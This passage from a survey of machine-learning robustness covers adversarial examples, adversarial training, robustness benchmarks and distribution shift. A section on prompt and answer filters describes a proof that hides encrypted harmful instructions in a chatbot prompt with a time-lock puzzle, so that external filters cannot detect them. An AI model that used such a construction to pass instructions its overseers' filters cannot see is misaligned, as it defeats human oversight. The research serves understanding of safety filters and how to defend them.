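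The proof is sound, but researchers dispute whether photographs resemble the constructed problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs do not. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture in four image collections to the nearest picture of a different class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between a test picture and a training picture of another class was 0.220, about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. Once they excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the smallest distances were at least three times the budget in all four collections.

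They also proved that if different classes always lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. It assigns each picture to the nearest class, and a picture that moves by less than r is still nearer to its own class than to any other. This proof doesn't apply to the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because the noise can take any value.

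However, the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Two random examples from that same problem, with its 10,000 noisy features, almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature. A sample from it would therefore easily pass the separation test at a budget of 0.06, even though the trade-off is certain there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distributions. Building their perfect classifier would also require knowing the full extent of every class, and nobody has that knowledge.

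The second premise has better support than the first. The experiment with relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, described earlier, showed that real photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, but not that the sturdy patterns are insufficient on their own. People recognise most photographs without being fooled by tiny changes, which suggests that the sturdy patterns are sufficient for many tasks. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using patterns that people ignore. A trade-off may therefore exist only for the last few points of accuracy.

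### How much data robust learning can need

Yang and colleagues also found that robustly trained models did much better on their training pictures than on new ones. More training data might reduce this gap. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how much data a simple problem requires in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

In their problem, the two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, one centred on θ and the other on −θ. Each coordinate of θ is typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is around d^(1/4), which is 10 if d is 10,000. A single labelled example is still enough to learn a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy, by using the example as an estimate of θ. Each of its 10,000 coordinates is a poor estimate, but the errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds them up.

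An attacker can stop them from cancelling. By shifting every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts, the attacker makes the errors add up instead. The defender then needs a decent estimate of each separate coordinate, which requires an average over roughly

n ≈ ε²√d examples, up to constant factors

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer examples; their lower limit is smaller by a factor of log d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a fixed perturbation budget, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of d.

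The result depends heavily on the type of data. In a second problem, every feature is +1 or −1, somewhat like the nearly black-and-white pixels of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Rounding each value to +1 or −1 removes any small change, so robustness no longer requires extra data. Colour photographs are probably closer to the first problem. When Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the model correctly classified almost all attacked training pictures but only 47% of attacked test pictures.

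### How large a robust model must be

A model needs about n parameters to fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take about n × d parameters, where d is again the number of dimensions. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If L is small, a small change to the input cannot move the output far. For a model with p parameters that fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels warrants, they showed that

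L ≥ roughly √(nd / p)

The proof bounds the probability that one fixed smooth function fits n partly random labels by about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent, in effect, about e^p different functions, so probably none of them fits unless p is at least about nd/L².

The result assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which a smooth function of a random input rarely strays far from its average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version without that condition. Stopping training before the model fits the noise also avoids the result. According to Bubeck and Sellke, training a small model to copy a large one does not help unless the large one is exponentially large.

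Bubeck and Sellke also made an estimate for real data, which they call highly speculative. For MNIST, the rule gives 1 to 10 million parameters, while models in earlier experiments had become robust at between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, it gives 10 to 100 billion, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They therefore suggested that ImageNet models might not yet be robust because they were too small. But the strict theorem supports this only loosely. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version of the bound with explicit constants, which include a factor of 1/512. Size is also necessary but not sufficient, so a huge model can still be fragile.

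### Limits on filtering prompts and answers

Developers of chatbots often add a filter, a separate program that checks prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no such filter works for every model. Their main theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's internals while in use, and lets ordinary prompts through. It also assumes that ordinary prompts are varied. Under these conditions, they construct a source of harmful prompts and a model that follows them, and prove that the filter cannot distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones.

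The construction hides an instruction in the random choices behind a text. A program that writes ordinary prompts picks each word partly at random. The attacker replaces the random bits with an encrypted instruction, which also looks random, so the prompt reads like any other. The key to the encryption is the solution of a time-lock puzzle, which the attacker includes. In the version Ball and colleagues use, the puzzle is to compute

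r^(2^t) mod N, where N is the product of two large secret primes

Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square a number t times in a row to decrypt the instruction, and using more computers doesn't speed this up. The attacker has a shortcut because they chose the primes. The model recovers the hidden bits from the prompt, does the t squarings, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter that can't run t steps won't detect anything unusual.

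This theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and this particular puzzle also requires that repeated squaring has no shortcut for anyone who lacks the primes. In two further theorems, the model cooperates with the attacker, using a shared secret key in one and a published key in the other. These theorems rest on more modest assumptions, the first that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist and the second that public-key encryption does. They rule out every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one slower than the model.

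On filtering answers, Ball and colleagues proved that any model has a counterpart whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can tell from the original's. This is the most artificial of the results, because the proof hides a puzzle in the output that no efficient program has time to solve, and defines harm by what the solution would reveal. They compare this standard to nature's verdict on an answer's consequences. The comparison may fit a business plan whose damage emerges years later, but not a recipe for poison, which a chemist can recognise on reading it.

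Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot achieve safety with filters outside the model, but they prove only that *some* models defeat all such filters. They concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, and an ordinary chatbot does not search its prompts for hidden puzzles. In the main construction, a second filter could still catch an openly harmful answer. The results matter most to someone who buys a model from a supplier they don't trust, like the bank with the backdoored loan model. They also give a reason to worry about a weak filter in front of a strong model, which may be able to decode requests that the filter cannot.

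### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proofs that rest on unproved assumptions can lose their support. One well-known assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions, needs time of at least 2^(cn) in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that take 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis but leaves the running time far above any polynomial. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that the algorithm gains nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer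 than about 2^6000 variables, more than any computer could store.

All the results in this section hold even if the hypothesis is false. Smoothing, layer-by-layer bounds, the trade-off theorem and the requirements for data and model size do not depend on any computation being hard. The NP-hardness of robust accuracy rules out a fast general method only if P ≠ NP, which the new algorithms do not contradict. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the speed-up to every problem that a computer could solve by guessing a solution and checking it. The search for an adversarial example is such a problem, so exact tests of robustness might become slightly faster in theory.

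The filter theorems and the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues rely on cryptographic assumptions, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Undermining these results would take a fast attack on particular cryptographic problems, and an algorithm that needs almost exponential time is too slow.

Advances in breaking cryptography are a greater threat to these results. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. A filter could open the puzzle described above if anyone learned to factor N quickly or built a large quantum computer. Ball and colleagues point to newer time-lock puzzles based on lattice problems, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum attack. One of their results would survive any advance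 in code-breaking because it needs no hardness assumption. It shows that if the model and the attacker share a secret key as long as the instruction, they can hide a single harmful prompt perfectly.

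## Benchmark experiments with small adversarial changes to inputs

Most image classifiers have no useful certificate of robustness, so researchers measure how well a classifier withstands small changes to its inputs by attacking it and counting the errors. They now use largely the same attacks on the same few image datasets, so anyone can compare defences from different years.

### Why a tiny change can flip a decision

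A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Half the weights are 0.1 and the other half are −0.1. An attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, a change people can hardly see.

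Changing one number moves the score by only 0.003. But the attacker can raise every number that has a positive weight and lower every number that has a negative one, so all the changes push the same way:

largest change in score = ε Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.1 ≈ 9.6

If the pixel values in ordinary pictures varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a shift of 9.6 would flip almost any decision. Real pixel values don't vary independently, so this is only a rough guide.

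If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each number, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.17. The well-aimed change moves the score about 55 times as far. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, here 3,072, so it grows as the number of inputs increases. An attacker can therefore fool a model that random noise of the same size barely affects.

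Neural networks are nonlinear, but they often behave as if they were linear when the input changes only slightly. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, then plays the same role as the weights in a linear model, because it gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each pixel value. An attacker with white-box access can compute this gradient easily.

Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade classifiers in 2013. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in a 2014 paper that imperceptible changes fool deep neural networks, and later researchers often credit them with discovering adversarial examples. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear argument like the one above. They also proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the full budget in a single step:

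x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on such altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed this into the method behind most robust image models today. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

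minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training. If the inner loss were close to zero for every example, no attack within the budget could succeed on those examples. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats this step:

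x ← clip(x + α × sign(∇ₓL))

Here α is the step size. If a pixel value has moved outside the budget, clipping returns it to the nearest edge. For a pixel value that was originally xᵢ and is now aᵢ, *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) gives the clipped value as min(xᵢ + ε, max(xᵢ − ε, aᵢ)). On CIFAR-10, researchers commonly use a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. The ten steps add up to more than twice the budget, so the attack has room to change direction.

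In one training iteration, the computer takes a batch of pictures, runs the ten steps on each, and computes the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels. Then it adjusts the parameters once. It has to generate new attacks in the next iteration because the model has changed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the compute for each such iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one.

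Training against a single-step attack takes much less compute but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that FGSM training with a perturbation budget of 2/255 gave a CIFAR-10 model 74.72% robust accuracy. With a budget of 12/255, the model still classified 80.23% of unmodified images correctly but none under strong attack.

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. They started it from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The similar losses support this but don't prove it, since a rare point with a much higher loss could still exist. Their CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks, and they invited other researchers to break it. Its accuracy under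 the later standard test is 44.04%. Few defences of that period held up as well when other researchers retested them.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An attack has many settings, such as the number and size of its steps, and poor choices make a defence look stronger than it is. According to *RoBIC* (2021), it was a cliché of the field that no two papers reported the same statistics for the same attack, model and pictures. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard to make results comparable. Their standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn:

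1. PGD with automatic step sizes, which tries to raise the usual training loss.
2. The same method with a loss based on differences between class scores, which stays the same if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant.
3. An attack that searches for the smallest change leading to a chosen wrong class.
4. A black-box attack, which uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures the model still classified correctly after the earlier ones. A picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. This can lower scores considerably. One model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% against 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

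The attacker has white-box access and, in the main settings, can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues exclude models that have no usable gradients, produce random outputs, or solve an optimisation problem during inference, because these features often hinder standard attacks without removing the errors. The rule also excludes randomised smoothing, even though it provides robustness certificates.

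A score under AutoAttack can still overstate a model's robustness, so the RobustBench leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a network, raised one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack better suited to the add-on lowered that accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the modified model second, below the same model without the add-on.

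### Robust accuracy since 2018

Each dated row below lists the RobustBench model that held the CIFAR-10 record at the end of that year. Robust accuracy is the model's lowest known accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Year | Extra training pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
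| 2019 | Real photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Real photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the improvement came from data. The WideResNet-70-16 design scored 57.14% without extra images, 65.87% with real ones and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic ones. The quality of the synthetic images also matters. A smaller design scored 63.38% with 100 million images from a 2021 project and 67.31% with 20 million from a newer image generator, although other training details may also have differed. Model size had a smaller effect. In a 2020 project that used extra real images, the larger design scored about three percentage points higher than the smaller one. These results agree with theorems by Schmidt and colleagues and by Bubeck and Sellke showing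 that robust learning can require more data and more parameters.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion web pictures. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.6% and 78.9% for the best earlier model in their comparison. To save computing power, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, then trained briefly on full-sized pictures with three-step attacks. This took about 12 times the computing power used for the previous best model; without the savings it would have taken about 250 times.

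Their model is missing from RobustBench. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the leaderboard's best ImageNet entry has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% ordinary accuracy. That entry uses MeanSparse, so a better-fitted attack might lower its score as well. Bunzel also found that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect later progress.

Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared robust models with undefended models of the same design and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has only 42.66% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in the problem they constructed, but in the CIFAR-10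 records above both kinds of accuracy rose together. Better data and larger models have apparently reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy but not eliminated it, since the best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate.

### How far more computing power can go

Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold the CIFAR-10 record, also tried to predict what further scaling would achieve. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. For data of a given quality, this formula fitted the loss under attack well:

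loss ≈ A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become, and it is lower for better pictures. The fit suggested that previous record-holders had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. A network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for an earlier network with 267 million parameters and the same training compute.

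In the longer-range forecast, accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data, and getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is up to a billion times what the record model needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Extrapolating this far is risky, and the estimate assumes that training methods do not improve.

To find out why accuracy should level off, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They judged 727 invalid because these no longer clearly showed their original subject. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. If people could classify every picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test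 set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Three colleagues are a small sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures have so few pixels that people misread some even without an attack. Still, some of the benchmark's "errors" are probably reasonable answers. The invalid pictures also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that the classes lie far apart. The photographs they measured were far apart, but an attacker can apparently turn some of them into pictures of another class within the usual limit on changes.

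Later work has extended adversarial training to models that handle both pictures and text. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied it throughout the training of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. On ImageNet, their version was 74.8% accurate on untouched pictures and 60.0% accurate under attack at 4/255, compared with 76.6% and 0% for an ordinary CLIP model. The loss of accuracy on untouched pictures was small, but the models differed in size and training data. Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computing power, a large increase for models that are already expensive to train.

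Another idea is to use the extra computing power when the model answers. Earlier researchers had found that many text attacks failed more often when a language model reasoned for longer, but altered pictures fooled a vision version of OpenAI's o1 model in 46% of cases, and still in 39% at the highest level of reasoning tested. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that a model must already be fairly robust to benefit, because otherwise the attack also stops it from following instructions. They told three models to ignore text in a picture while an attacker altered the picture to make them repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder on the model with the most adversarial training and had little effect on one with less. It did not help the undefended model, on which the attack succeeded within 300 steps. Longer reasoning may therefore make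 adversarially trained models more robust, but it cannot replace that training.

### Changes the budget leaves out

A model that is robust to one kind of change is only partly robust to others. Wang, Li and colleagues also tested ImageNet models under an ℓ2 limit of 2 and an ℓ1 limit of 75, where ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The four models below were trained only against small changes to every pixel value (ℓ∞).

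| Model | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues' largest | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 75 can change 75 of an image's roughly 150,000 pixel values from one extreme to the other. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all of them by 4/255, for a total change of more than 2,300. The ℓ1 attack does far more damage despite its much smaller total, because the models never trained against concentrated changes. Scale helped against the ℓ1 attack too, but the largest model still misclassified more than half the images.

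When Zimmerli and colleagues gave standard ImageNet networks some adversarial training, the networks coped better with changes in structure but not with shifts in colour. Real attackers, such as those who put stickers on road signs, have no reason to stay within a benchmark's limit on the size of changes.

Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. They support a fixed limit on the size of the changes because it makes defences comparable. Without an agreed limit, each team could choose one that suited its own defence. They add that researchers chose these limits to keep an image's correct label the same. A low score is much more informative about real use than a high one, since an attacker who can do anything can also make small changes.

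Even the comparison between models holds only for one kind of change. The larger of the two ConvNeXt models in the table does better under the ℓ∞ limit but worse under the other two. A buyer who used the leaderboard to choose between them could pick the one that is weaker against the attacks they face. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues for testing each model under all three kinds of limit, to expose failures that testing under only one would miss.

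### Average-case robustness

AutoAttack looks for the worst change within the budget. For many uses, such as a camera with a noisy sensor, the typical change matters more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure this as probabilistic robustness, the probability that a model's answer stays correct after a random change:

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn at random within the budget

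The benchmark covers 229 models and seven image datasets. It averages each model's results over the images that the model classifies correctly without noise. The results below are for one network design on CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Stays correct, noise 0.03 | Stays correct, noise 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass through the data |
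| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% | 3 |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% | 30 |

The ordinary model almost always withstood the smaller noise but never AutoAttack, as the linear example would suggest. Training on random noise did not help against an attacker either. Drawing many random changes and training on the most damaging ones scored 41.79% against ten-step PGD but 0% against AutoAttack.

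Adversarial training improved robustness to both adversarial and random changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed only at random changes. But their robustness measure excludes pictures that the model gets wrong before any noise is added, and adversarial training increases the number of those. Multiplying a model's ordinary accuracy by its robustness score gives approximately the share of all pictures it gets right both before and after the noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is 93% with ordinary training, 93% with random-noise training and 84% with adversarial training. At 0.12, it is 45% with ordinary training and 80% with adversarial training. But their model trained on Gaussian noise also reaches 80%, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.32%. Noise training may therefore be the better choice when noise is expected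 but attacks are not, and it takes about a tenth as long as adversarial training.

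## Experiments with changed conditions and no attacker

The data a model receives can change after training. The noise in a camera sensor may change, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a company may start serving customers in another country. Researchers call any difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use a distribution shift. In most experiments on distribution shift, nobody searches for the model's weak points, so the results measure typical harm rather than the worst possible harm.

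### Kinds of distribution shift

Write P(x, y) for how often input x occurs together with correct answer y. It splits into two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

If only P(x) changes, the model receives different inputs, but the right answer to each stays the same. For example, ecologists train a model on pictures from some automatic wildlife cameras and then use it on pictures from cameras elsewhere. The angles, lighting and backgrounds differ, but the correct label for a picture of a zebra is still "zebra".

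If only the mix of classes P(y) changes, some classes become more common and others less, but examples of each class look the same as before. Suppose a model detects 90% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, 90% of the people it flags are ill. In a screening programme where 1% of people are ill, only about 8% of the people it flags are ill.

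The relation P(y | x) can also change, which researchers call concept drift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) mentions hospitals that change a clinical procedure or the definition of a label. The same patient record may then need a different answer. If it does, a fixed model that was right about that record becomes wrong, however robust it is, and somebody has to supply new labels or instructions. The best-known tests mostly cover changed inputs and changed mixes of groups, so they give little guidance on concept drift.

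### ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and WILDS

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged ImageNet's test pictures in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They called the result ImageNet-C and asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the aim was to see how models cope with new ones. Some corruptions hide the subject more than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network:

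corruption error = 100 × (model's error rates, summed over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed the same way)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. Lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Its advantage over AlexNet was larger on undamaged pictures, where it made 55% as many errors.

The pattern has since reversed. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6, the best in its comparison, for a model with 7 billion parameters. That model makes about 27% as many errors as AlexNet on undamaged pictures and about 20% as many on damaged ones.

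A much milder change also lowers accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to build ImageNet's original test set. They took pictures from the same photo site and a similar period, paid online workers to check them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images. Models' accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on this new set, ImageNetV2. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

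Chance could account for only about one point of the drop in accuracy. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking barely changed. If years of tuning against the original test pictures had inflated the old scores, the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they tested the models on only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

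The highest ImageNetV2 score listed in *DINOv3* is 83.2%, from a model that scores 89.5% on the original test. The gap between the two tests has shrunk to about six points.

Koh and colleagues wanted shifts that occur in real applications, so they worked with specialists to assemble ten datasets. The table gives six of their results for ordinary training.

| Task | New conditions | Measure | Comparison score | Score in new conditions |
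| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the animal in a photograph | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Classify land use from satellite pictures | Later years | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Predict stars from product reviews | New reviewers | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9% | 53.8% |
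| Complete computer code | New code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Macro F1 is the average across species of a score that falls with both missed animals and false identifications. The comparison score usually comes from familiar conditions, but for comments and reviews it is the average over everyone. The model will always score below that average on some reviewers, so the gap would exist even without a shift. Koh and colleagues found similar differences between reviewers whether or not the model had seen their earlier reviews.

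They also chose datasets because performance dropped, and left out others where it did not drop appreciably, such as datasets for recognising objects in driving scenes from different places. The table is therefore evidence that real shifts can seriously reduce performance, but not of how often they do.

By 2023, researchers had raised the score on new wildlife cameras to 46.0 by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The same model scored 59.9 on familiar cameras. The gap between the two scores had narrowed from 16 points to 14, while both scores had risen by much more than that.

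### Accuracy in old and new conditions

Models that are more accurate in familiar conditions are usually more accurate in new ones too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in new conditions against its accuracy in familiar ones. They rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell-curve function from randomised smoothing. The points then lay close to a straight line, which explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for the satellite pictures. Longer training, other settings or more data of the same kind only moved a model along the line.

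Miller and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem. Two classes form clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with noise σ in every direction. A linear classifier has weights θ, scaled to length 1, and its accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

In the new conditions, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

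Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second differs between classifiers, but a random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen beforehand, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d.

This depends on the change being independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ = −θ, so that θ·Δ = −1. This makes the effect about √d times as large, as in the linear model of cats and dogs. Pretraining can also remove the independence, but in a way that helps the model, if the extra data contain information about the new conditions.

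The line also fails in some experiments without an attacker. Among models that were 95% accurate on tumour slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so the new hospital could not have used their usual test scores to choose between them. On CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added independently to each pixel value, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as ordinary pictures have, the line explained 93%.

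Models trained on very different data can also depart from the linear trend between accuracy on undamaged pictures and accuracy on corrupted ones. In the DINOv3 comparison, SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on undamaged ImageNet pictures (89.1% against 88.4%), but its mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better, is 30.0 against 19.6. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 kinds of corruption in which the robustness of vision-language models correlated only weakly with their accuracy.

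### Effective robustness and CLIP

A model can do well in new conditions simply because it is better at everything. To separate the two, researchers compute effective robustness, a model's height above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy in new conditions − accuracy predicted from old conditions

Recht and colleagues' formula predicts a model's ImageNetV2 accuracy, in percent, as 1.11 × its accuracy on the original test − 20.2. The prediction for DINOv3 is 77.9%, and the model scores 81.4%, so its effective robustness is 3.5 points. This is a rough estimate, because no model in the 2019 study scored above 83% on the original test, and extending the line on the rescaled axes would give a smaller gap.

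CLIP and similar models were the first to rise far above the line. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6 (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*). People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. But CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. OpenAI trained it on 400 million web pictures with captions instead of class labels, using a "contrastive" loss that rewards matching each picture with its own caption. Users also choose the classes by writing text prompts.

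Fang and colleagues tested these explanations separately. To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models.

Then they did the reverse, removing most of the language from a collection of about 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They started from a model trained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting model had similar effective robustness to a CLIP model trained on the full collection with its captions. It was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

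Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness. Some prompts raised it, but only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would. Earlier experiments had shown that using more or less of the same data doesn't change effective robustness, so the remaining possible explanation was the source of the training pictures.

The two main experiments support each other well, since adding captions didn't create the effect and removing most of them didn't destroy it. It is less clear what made the pictures better. Fang and colleagues credit the pictures' diversity, but they compared whole collections and did not vary diversity alone. The models they trained were also much less accurate than OpenAI's.

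### Data augmentation and broad pretraining

The simplest defence is to make the training data more varied. Data augmentation alters each training picture at random, in a new way each time the model trains on it, and keeps the correct label. Cropping and mirroring are common alterations. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions, and AugMix combines several chains of random alterations.

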